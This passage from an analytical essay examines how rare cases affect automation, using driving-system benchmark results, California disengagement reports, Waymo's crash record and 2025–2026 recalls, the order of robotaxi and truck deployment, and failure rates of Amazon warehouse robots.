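| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions supplied by the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Simulator data and hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 receives the position of every object, so perception errors cannot explain its failures, which rose from 15% of routes to 42%. Scores fell most on routes where the car had to do something unusual, such as stop and wait behind a complete blockage. On those routes, the combined score of the four best learned systems fell by 53.6%. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive on at full speed. When the researchers put a wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road, all four systems' scores fell from near perfect to zero.

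Built-in language knowledge did not always prevent this. SimLingo lost more of its successes than TransFuser++, which has no language model. Orion lost the fewest, but it succeeded on barely half of the familiar routes.

The planner with hand-written rules did well because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. People did the learning, one type of situation at a time. The planner's score also shows that the altered routes were solvable.

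These results suggest that current driving systems do not reason about unfamiliar scenes as people do. They are weaker evidence about what is possible, because most of the systems are research models trained on a small set of simulated objects and situations. A system trained on only a few kinds of obstacle is unlikely to learn a general concept of an obstacle. The Alpamayo result suggests that training on real driving from many cities gives a system a better chance of handling unfamiliar scenes.

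An unfamiliar case does not always cause a failure. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes a new kind of stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops and nobody notices the error. Each unfamiliar input still carries some chance of a mistake, and the chance of at least one mistake grows as a system meets more of them. The relevant number for automation is therefore the share of new types that a system gets wrong. Fail2Drive puts that share at 39% or more for the learned systems of early 2026, in scenes that its designers chose to be difficult.

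### When work produces its own training data

Whether lessons carry over also matters for the whole economy. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia built a mathematical model in which doing a task produces the data for automating it. A call centre, for example, accumulates transcripts whether people or machines answer the phones. In the model, more data makes machines more productive at a task, with diminishing returns, and machines take over the task once they can do it more cheaply than people.

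Suppose first that data from one task is useless for any other. The outcome then depends on how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, compared with how fast the benefit of extra data shrinks. If substitution is difficult, the economy still needs the tasks with little data, so work on them continues, their data builds up, and in the long run machines take over every task. If substitution is easy, investment can concentrate on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the others permanently.

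Even where full automation comes, the last stage can be slow. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks done by people shrinks as a power of time. With an invented exponent of −1/2, for example, a share of 20% after ten years would fall to 10% after forty years and 5% after 160. Farboodi and colleagues describe the remainder as a "fat tail" of tasks that machines could do, but that people do more cheaply at the going price of computing. When they also let capital accumulate, economic growth becomes explosive, so they don't predict a slow ending in every case.

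Spillovers, where data from one task also helps with related tasks, change the result. If a chain of such links connects every task to every other, full automation follows in the long run, however easily tasks substitute for one another. Progress may still be uneven, because a core of closely linked tasks with plenty of data can advance quickly while useful data takes a long time to reach tasks with weak links to the core.

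This reason to expect some tasks to stay with people for a long time has nothing to do with rare cases. The model treats a task's data as a single stock, so it counts a thousand routine parcel claims the same as a thousand different disasters. It also has no minimum standard of reliability, so a machine that makes more mistakes is only less productive, however much harm the mistakes do. The model leaves out skill too, because it assumes workers are equally productive at every task.

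Researchers therefore cannot use the model to test whether varied rare cases delay automation more than skill does. They could add a long tail of rare cases by making the benefit of extra data run out sooner in some tasks than in others. They could also let experience spill over between the rare cases within one task, much as it does between tasks, so that experience of flooded roads, for example, would help a self-driving car on icy ones.

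### One repair or many

The two views of learning predict different results when engineers train a system on one type of failure. If the system learns case by case, the training will remove that type and leave the rest. If it learns something general, other types of failure should become rarer too. Improvement on the trained type doesn't show which view is right, because both predict it.

To test whether a system can handle new kinds of cases, engineers could sort past failures into types, train the system on some and hold back the others. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of failure and engineers repair five. Total failures would fall by 25% if the repairs helped only those five types, and by 62.5% if they also halved the failures of the other 15. Repeating the test would show whether each round of repairs helps the held-back types more than the last round did, which must happen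 if the system is to avoid needing more and more work for each extra nine of reliability.

Results so far are mixed. Sun and colleagues found that their planner scored higher in all four reported categories than their own reproduction of the system it was based on. The gain was 0.35 points at intersections, 0.25 with pedestrians, 0.25 with cyclists and 0.12 at construction sites. But these gains came from a change to the planner's design, and a better design can improve scores in every category even if each new example teaches the system only about its own type of case.

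Henry Liu describes the opposite experience with training, which he calls the "seesaw problem." Engineers find a fault, train on simulated variations of it, and later discover another side of the same fault or a new one. If the repair causes the new faults, the system is doing worse than case-by-case learning, since failures of the held-back types would rise. Repeated software recalls, such as Waymo's, would also need sorting by type of fault. A second recall for another form of the same fault would suggest that the first repair taught the cars little beyond the examples they trained on, while a recall for an unrelated fault would fit either view.

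## What does the record of self-driving cars show?

Waymo's recalls are one of two public records of what self-driving cars get wrong. The other, older record comes from California, which since 2014 has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report how often a test driver took over. Driving also lets us test predictions about the order of automation, because many people in the industry expected driverless trucks on motorways to arrive before driverless taxis in cities.

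### Disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the self-driving system because of a failure or a concern. Companies with a Californian testing permit have had to report their test miles and disengagements every year, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the twelve months to 30 November 2025.

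The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any system that needs constant human supervision. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. That omission is large for Waymo, whose Californian test cars drove about 3.3 million miles in the reporting year. By March 2026, its driverless fleet was covering more than that every week.

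The table shows the average number of miles between disengagements for three companies.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | about 1,700 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 60,682 | 646 |

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, reported the two earliest Waymo figures, which are the company's own, in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Claims Journal published the DMV's figures for 2019. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a tally of DMV data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that was criticising a plan by Uber, Nuro's partner, to limit its legal liability. In 2025, Waymo drove 3,346,708 test miles with 174 disengagements, Zoox drove 1,213,646 with 20, and Nuro drove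 157,561 with 244.

### Why the figures cannot rank companies

Zoox's figure for 2025 was three times as good as Waymo's, and Nuro's was three times worse than its own a year earlier, but it isn't safe to conclude that Zoox had the better system or that Nuro's had got worse. The DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

One reason is that disengagements vary widely in seriousness. Companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so Templeton recommends replaying each event in a simulator to find out what the car would have done. The replay may show that the driver had no reason to worry, that another road user was at fault, that the car would have drifted harmlessly out of its lane, or that it would have hit someone. The software also hands over control when one of its own diagnostic checks fails, often when there is no danger.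 Each of these events counts as one disengagement. Templeton puts the human rate of minor scrapes at roughly one per 100,000 miles, but he still thought 11,000 miles between disengagements was a good figure because so few disengagements would have ended in a collision.

Disengagement rates also depend on where a company tests. In 2019 Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and others also used suburbs and freeways, where drivers usually intervene less often. Tesla reported a single 12-mile drive that year with no disengagements, which on this measure is a perfect record. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck developer Aurora, objected that counting disengagements could also lead drivers to avoid switching the system on in awkward places.

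Small counts make these rates noisy. If Zoox's disengagements happen independently at a steady rate, 20 in a year are compatible with an average of anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles between them.

Following one company over time removes some of these problems, but Waymo's series is still hard to interpret. Its average distance between disengagements grew by a factor of about 1.7 between 2018 and 2025, which is roughly a quarter of a nine of reliability in seven years. Over roughly the same period, the company went from a small service in suburban Phoenix, with around 1,500 paying users, to about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. The series probably stayed nearly flat while Waymo improved quickly because its most dependable driving moved out of the reports when it became a commercial service, and because test drivers spend their time on whatever is still difficult, such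 as new areas, vehicles and software.

### Why they cannot measure a tail

A disengagement rate also doesn't measure how varied the surprises are. Koopman's two imaginary cars met surprises at the same rate, but one met 100 types and the other 100,000.

The Good–Turing estimate would require the cause of each disengagement. California made companies describe what triggered each one, including the weather, the traffic and any construction nearby. If, for example, 58 of Waymo's 174 disengagements had causes that appeared only once in the year, the chance that the next disengagement would have a new cause would be about one in three. However, each company writes its own descriptions, and Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, complained after the 2019 reports that companies were not explaining the circumstances adequately. A label such as "software fault" could cover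 a single type of case or many.

In February 2026 the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports. The new rules became final on 28 April, with some taking effect at once and others in stages. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will report system failures, vehicles that become stuck, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Since 1 July police have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty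 deployment* (2026).

These measures are better suited to studying rare cases, because a car that stops and cannot continue has often met a situation it doesn't understand, and a police notice at least identifies the rule the car broke. The proposal extends several of these measures to commercial service, where most of the miles are driven, and adds the mileage needed to calculate rates. But most of the new data will still be counts, and someone will have to sort the events into types to learn how long the tail of rare cases is.

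### Safer on average

Waymo calculates that its cars have about 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has also found a large advantage.

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies report nearly every bump, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving with no one at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same four cities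 would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample there was small. San Francisco's streets are crowded and steep, so the smaller advantage there might mean that varied conditions reduce a machine's lead. It might also reflect how often San Franciscans report their crashes, or how carefully they drive.

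David Harkey, the institute's president, noted that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. These problems cause mistakes even in ordinary situations. A self-driving car that avoids them can do much better than the average human on ordinary trips and still make mistakes that nearly any sober adult would avoid in unusual situations. Waymo's recalls include several such mistakes.

### Five recalls in twelve months

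Waymo rarely has to take its cars to a workshop for a recall. It owns the cars, so it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and changes the software or where the cars may drive. It filed these five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Situation | Recall | Vehicles | Events behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
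| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software |
| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car in floodwater | Fewer places and times of operation |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cars entering | New software, after a halt to freeway driving |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
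| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software |

Waymo's cars had long recognised school buses, so the school-bus fault was not a case of a car meeting something new. American traffic law requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software also had a feature for moving out of the way of vehicles with priority, such as public buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

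An engineer's list of situations would have contained "stopped school bus", and the cars would have passed the test in July. An improvement elsewhere in the software caused the fault, much as in Liu's seesaw problem. The tail model of rare cases assumes that a system never forgets a type it has learned, so it cannot account for this. School buses are also not especially rare for a large fleet. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, it knew of one incident in detail, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the investigators concluded from that mileage that earlier incidents were likely.

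The flood is a better example of a rare case. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and attributed the defect to the car's response, since the sensors had detected the water. On the same day, in response to this one event, the company stopped its whole fleet from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

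In the collision behind the hand-signal recall, the car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each element is familiar, but the combination, like Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, would be easy to leave off any list of things to teach the car.

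### Closed lanes and cones

Construction zones account for more of the documented incidents than the floods and hand signals do. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

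These 13 events happened on only three dates. All the cars ran the same software, so when one misread a closure, the next to arrive was likely to misread it too. A dozen human drivers would vary in eyesight, attention and local knowledge, and most would follow the cones. The tail model assumes that cases arrive independently, but a fleet's cases do not, so 13 events at two or three sites are closer to three pieces of evidence about the tail than to 13. The advantage of shared software is that one successful repair reaches every car.

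Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May events, updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, prioritise those zones over other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

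In the Bay Area, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The California DMV responded by banning the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market where it had been driving on them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

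These incidents were so rare that the disengagement reports gave little warning of them. If Waymo was still driving at least the 4 million miles a week it had reached in March, the 11 closed-lane incidents happened about once every 2 million miles. A failure that rare would turn up once or twice in a year of Waymo's Californian test driving, among some 170 other disengagements. Closed-lane incidents were still about 40 times as frequent, per mile, as the serious crashes in Waymo's safety record. A low rate of serious crashes is therefore compatible with a recurring failure at road closures.

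The ban also matters for how reliable a system has to be. The standard in the earlier arithmetic came from human death rates, and Waymo far exceeds it on serious crashes. But California acted without waiting for a death or an injury, because the regulator judged that repeatedly entering places with construction workers and equipment was too dangerous, however good Waymo's average safety record was. So rare cases can delay a task's automation even when the machine is already safer overall than the people it replaces, if they lead to conspicuous mistakes that people seldom make.

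### Did the repairs work?

The two faults that returned are the closest thing in Waymo's record to a test of whether a repair carries over to related failures.

Waymo finished installing the new software meant to prevent school bus violations on 17 November 2025. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after that update. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

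The original fault did not cause all of these incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. The software had stopped the car correctly but was uncertain about the scene, and the remote assistant made the mistake. The police may record this as the same offence as the failures of the previous autumn, although the cause was different. Human drivers are also a poor standard of comparison here, since Waymo looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided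 on its recall.

The closed-lane incidents are stronger evidence that a repair did not carry over to similar cases. The June update dealt with freeway construction zones, but within four months the cars were again entering closed freeway lanes. The later incidents may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter to the software, such as how the cones were arranged or whether police cars were present. If so, the cars learned to handle some closures without learning the general rule to stay out of closed lanes, as we would expect if they learn case by case.

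Missing mileage data and a growing fleet weaken that conclusion. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods, so incidents per freeway mile could have fallen while the number of incidents stayed about the same. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. If each car drove as far as before, a type of case that came up twice a month across the fleet in late 2025 would come up about three times a month a year later.

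The recalls also overstate how often failures repeat. Nearly all the events in them involve stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes, and the flood and the hand signals account for one each. But companies and regulators look for patterns, and a car's single odd mistake seldom leads to a recall unless it is very dangerous. The recalls are therefore most likely to leave out the one-off failures that would reveal a long tail.

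### Taxis before trucks

A motorway has no pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or oncoming cars, and a truck can drive on one for hours without turning. If varied situations are what delay automation, motorway trucking should have been automated before city taxis. There was also a stronger financial reason to automate trucking, since American companies spend far more on truck drivers than on taxi drivers.

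The order turned out to be the reverse, with driverless taxis well ahead of driverless trucks. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 cities. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Its competitor Kodiak had not yet started its driverless long-haul service in September 2026. Kodiak estimated then that its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete, and it still planned to launch by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). It was also carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles, but with a safety driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

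The law explains part of the delay. Until April 2026, California did not allow self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds on its roads. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks there in August (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026), days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Under those rules, a company must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, compared with 50,000 miles at each stage for cars. National rules would help trucks that cross state lines, but in September the federal government was still only planning them (Lockridge, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*,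 2026).

But the law cannot explain everything. Texas had already allowed driverless trucks, and Kodiak's safety case was unfinished for other reasons. Waymo allows a cleaner comparison of city streets and freeways, because the company, the kind of car and most of the regulators were the same. It offered the public driverless rides on city streets for about five years before it added freeways in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). In 2026 it had to stop freeway rides in California twice (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), while the city service kept running. Freeways came later even for cars, though some of the delay may have been a business choice, since many taxi trips never need a freeway.

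Speed is probably the main reason. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 84 metres from 65 mph, not counting the distance it travels before the brakes are applied. On a freeway, a system therefore has to recognise an unusual situation from much further away. A fully loaded truck can weigh about 15 times as much as one of Waymo's cars, and at 65 mph it has roughly 100 times the kinetic energy of that car at 25 mph.

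Low speed also lets a car handle many kinds of rare case with one response. A taxi that does not understand what is happening on a city street can usually stop, wait and ask for help, whether the obstacle is a parade, a burst water main or a film crew. Stopping may annoy the drivers behind it, and California now counts vehicles that get stuck, but it seldom kills anyone. Stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous, so there the system needs to work out what it is dealing with. City streets may produce many more types of rare case than freeways, yet require the system to learn the right response to fewer of them.

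Self-driving cars also have a stricter human standard to meet on highways. By Templeton's rough figures, Americans have one fatal accident per 80 million miles of driving overall, but one per 180 million on highways. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, a system would have to drive about 540 million highway miles without a death to show that it matches people, more than twice as many as for driving in general.

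The tail model can produce this order. In its illustrative figures, reaching 99.99% reliability took 14,000 cases with the thin geometric tail, while reaching 99% took 4,800 with the heavier tail (*s* = 2). A task with fewer rare cases can therefore take longer to automate if its failure rate must be 100 times lower.

The comparison mostly counts against the claim about rare cases. Variety alone predicted the wrong order for taxis and heavy trucks. Skill level did better, because driving a heavy truck takes a special licence and more training than driving a taxi, although the difference in skill is unlikely to have caused the difference in timing. The claim holds only if it is modified to consider the number of rare cases that a system cannot handle safely by stopping, together with the harm done by getting one wrong. Much of the modified claim's predictive power comes from the harm.

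One pair of tasks is limited evidence. Neither task is fully automated, since Waymo's cars rely on remote staff for some cases and cover only parts of the country. The assumption that motorways have fewer rare cases is also based on what ordinary driving looks like, but motorway driving has rare cases too, such as ramp closures, lines of cones and police slowing traffic. A fair count would need records of human drivers, sorted in the same way for both kinds of road.

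If the modified claim is right that being able to stop safely matters more than variety, companies should be able to automate the trucks that move trailers around freight yards before they automate long-haul driving. Yard trucks work among people on foot, badly parked vehicles and loose pallets, which is more clutter than a motorway has, but they move at walking pace.

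## Why do warehouse robots do some simple jobs and not others?

The goods on those trailers end up in warehouses, where people and robots share another set of simple jobs: stowing products on shelves, picking them out when customers order them, packing them, sorting the parcels by destination, and moving goods between these stages. None of this work needs a certificate or long training, and the people who do it often work in the same building, for the same employer and at similar pay. If skill level decided the order of automation, robots should have taken over all these jobs at about the same time.

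By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots alongside its 1.5 million workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*). Most of the robots carry things, and only a few thousand, well under 1%, are arms that can pick up a product or a parcel. This breakdown comes from *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅, 2026), a Chinese business site's article about an interview with Scott Dresser, a vice-president in Amazon's robotics business.

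Training and pay do not account for dexterity in this comparison, because nearly all adults can pull a book from a tight shelf and no employer pays extra for it. The task may still be hard for a machine, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

| Job | What varies | Use of robots | Success per attempt | Robot's speed against a person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shelves | Load, traffic on the floor | At Amazon since 2013, now most of its robots | – | – |
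| Sorting parcels | Size, material, place in the heap | Up to 5 million parcels a day by 2023 | 93.7% | – |
| Picking products from containers | Almost any product | Houston from 2023, Shreveport from 2024 | – | – |
| Stowing on fabric shelves | Product, and what is already there | Over 500,000 stows by 2025 | 85.9% | 224 an hour against 243 |
| Picking from fabric shelves | Product, and what blocks it | About 12,000 orders by March 2025 | 90.9% | – |
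| Packing | Product, bag and box | Factory trial at Siemens in 2026 | – | – |

### Moving shelves and sorting parcels

Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, was selling shelf-moving robots by 2007. Tina, who worked on the machines, writes in the essay *Bellum Longum et Desertum* (2026) that Amazon first used one in its own warehouses in 2013, for bulky goods such as dog food. The robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it along a grid of floor markers to a workstation, where a person takes out the product.

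A current model, Hercules, can lift about 567 kg, and Amazon says its camera can tell people, shelves and other robots apart. Hercules never handles the products themselves, so for its purposes a shelving unit full of shampoo differs from one full of books only in weight, and the millions of products in a building add almost no variety to its job. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

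Parcels vary more. Amazon's Robin arm uses suction cups to lift parcels one at a time from a heap on a conveyor belt and put each on a mobile robot. The heap can contain rigid boxes, soft plastic bags and padded envelopes, some of them half buried, and the software has no data on how the weight inside each parcel is distributed. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin arms were handling up to 5 million parcels a day.

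Robin's software first chose picks by rules, such as starting with the largest parcel or the one on top. These rules worked on ordinary heaps but failed on edge cases, and Li and colleagues concluded that adding rules to cover every situation soon becomes unmanageable. They trained a model on about 395,000 recorded picks to predict which would succeed. Failures were rare in the records, so they deliberately included more of them in the training data. Driving researchers discard uneventful miles for a similar reason.

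In a test of about 1.16 million picks per method, the best set of rules succeeded 92.28% of the time and the model 93.73%. The model therefore had about a fifth fewer failures, which is less than a tenth of a nine of reliability (a full nine is a tenfold cut in failures).

Robin can be used on this scale despite failing one pick in 16 because, after a failed pick, it looks at the heap again and chooses another. If attempts were independent, it would fail twice on only about 0.4% of parcels. The true share is probably higher, since a parcel that is awkward to pick once is likely to be awkward again.

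Amazon's most ambitious known plan also concerns sealed parcels. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes Project Tetromino, an internal initiative for the buildings where parcels are loaded into delivery vans. The project may use technology from the start-up Boxbot that puts parcels in the right order for loading.

### Picking and stowing loose products

Robots have to handle products before they can pack them, and Amazon introduced the Sparrow arm for this in 2022. At a Houston warehouse, workers take ordered products out of containers, and Sparrow then gathers what is left into fuller containers. When Amazon opened its Shreveport warehouse in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Sparrow could handle 200 million different goods.

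Fabric shelves have proved harder. The mobile robots carry these shelves, which are about 2.5 metres tall and divided into compartments about a foot square. Amazon packs different products tightly into each compartment and stretches elastic bands across the front to stop them falling out.

People stow products on such shelves more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls the bands aside with a hook, pushes together the products already in the compartment with a thin metal plank, and feeds the new product into the gap with two paddles that have built-in conveyor belts.

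The robot succeeded in 85.9% of 100,000 attempts to stow a product. In another 9.3%, it could not fit the product in but kept hold of it, so the product went back into the queue. The remaining 4.8% were defects, in which something fell to the floor, got damaged or was left sticking out. In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 products an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243.

This is a large advance on the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a 2015 contest for research teams. The best robot there picked about 30 products an hour with a 16% failure rate, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), while a person could pick about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task.

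Stowing is still partly automated. A worker checks each product, takes out liquids and damaged goods, and feeds three robot cells. If each cell keeps up 224 stows an hour, that worker supports 672 stows an hour instead of making 243 by hand. This would save nearly two-thirds of the labour, before counting the people who pick up what the robots drop. The robot's design target is to stow 80% of the warehouse's products.

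Another robot, Vulcan Pick, picks items from the same shelves. Park, Kulick and colleagues tested it in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025 (*Vulcan Pick*). Software first examined photographs of the shelves and sent human pickers the requests that looked too hard for the robot. Between January and March, 6,561 requests passed this filter. The robot attempted 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of the requests it received.

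Park and colleagues write that the system handles up to 80% of customer requests, but the trial figures suggest that it handled far fewer. Without the filter, the robot failed to plan a pick for more than 60% of requests. With the filter, that fell to 19%. If the filter alone caused the drop, it must have held back about half of all requests, so the robot completed at most about 35% of the total. The completed share would be higher if the planning software also improved in the meantime.

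Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms during 2026, and Dresser expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027. According to a July 2026 btw.media overview, the harder picking and stowing jobs still relied on filters, repeated attempts and handing work to people.

In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon no longer uses it, though the underlying technology will continue, according to a 25 February 2026 update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). The update gives no reason, so the episode is not evidence for any particular explanation.

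The German engineering company Siemens has tried using vision-language-action models, the kind that NVIDIA built for driving, to pack products. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the work, which began in a laboratory and moved to the factory floor. The engineers recorded 2,535 training examples and changed the packing method because the robot struggled with two steps that people do without thinking. It could not reliably shake a bag to settle the contents, partly because the model has no memory and loses track of a repeated movement. It also struggled to curl the bag to fit the package.

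### How picks and stows go wrong

Some picks fail before the robot's arm reaches for the product. For 8% of the requests sent to Vulcan, the software found no way to grip the product that was likely to work and would avoid a collision, often because only a narrow edge faced outwards. In another 7%, the product was under or behind others, and in 3%, the software could not confidently identify it.

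When the arm did try and fail, it usually missed the product (65% of recorded failures). A suction cup needs a fairly flat surface to form a seal, and a weak seal breaks when the product catches on the raised lip at the front of the compartment.

Another 26% were multi-picks, in which the arm brought out more than one product. When an arm lifts a product straight out of a container, the other products' weight keeps them in place. On a shelf the arm pulls sideways, so friction can drag a neighbouring product out too. The rest were drops outside the conveyor (4%), wrong products (3%), such as black earbuds instead of white ones, and damage (2%).

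A camera on Vulcan's arm tracks every product in the compartment during a pick. If the seal breaks, the arm can try again at the product's new position, and if a neighbour starts to slide out, it can push both products back. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

Soft products are hard to stow because the robot judges its progress partly by the forces it senses. In one example from Hudson and colleagues, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downwards and slid off. The toy gave way so easily that the robot sensed nothing unusual and let go. Very thin products, 2 millimetres or less, are hard to stow for a similar reason, because the robot can hardly detect through its paddles whether it is still holding one.

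The robot does worse when compartments are full. When there was already room for the product, it succeeded 90.7% of the time and caused defects in 3.6% of attempts. When it had to push other products aside first, it succeeded 66.7% of the time and caused defects in 9.7% of attempts. Some products are too heavy or rigid to move, and the camera cannot see everything behind the front row. The hook also failed to clear the bands completely in 4.8% of stows, and a band that catches a product can fling it back out.

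### Few causes or many?

About nine in ten of Vulcan's failures are missed picks or multi-picks. But these labels describe what happened, and each can cover many causes, just as "software fault" could in the reports on self-driving cars.

The causes of damage in stowing are more spread out. Over 25% of the damage came from products hitting the floor, 14% from books whose pages folded back during insertion, 10% from crushed lightweight boxes and 6% from the plank striking products. Other causes account for nearly half. Books are a clear example of a product type that repeatedly causes trouble, and Hudson and colleagues suggest that separate rules for them may be worthwhile.

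Park and colleagues have seen the mix of failures change. At first they improved Vulcan by finding the most common failure and fixing it, which worked well because many failures had the same cause. They expect this to become less efficient as the remaining causes become more specialised, so they are exploring robots that learn movements from simulated versions of past failures, partly to deal with what they call "long tails of failure cases". We would expect this pattern if the failures had a heavy tail, but five broad categories of failure are too coarse for a Good–Turing estimate of it.

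Treating each product as a separate case makes rare cases look much too common. *ARMBench* (2023), a dataset from an Amazon warehouse, covers about 235,000 picks of 190,000 different objects. Even if no object appeared more than twice, about 145,000 appeared only once. If the picks are a fair sample, the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next object is new at about 62% or more. A robot that had to learn each product separately would fail on most picks.

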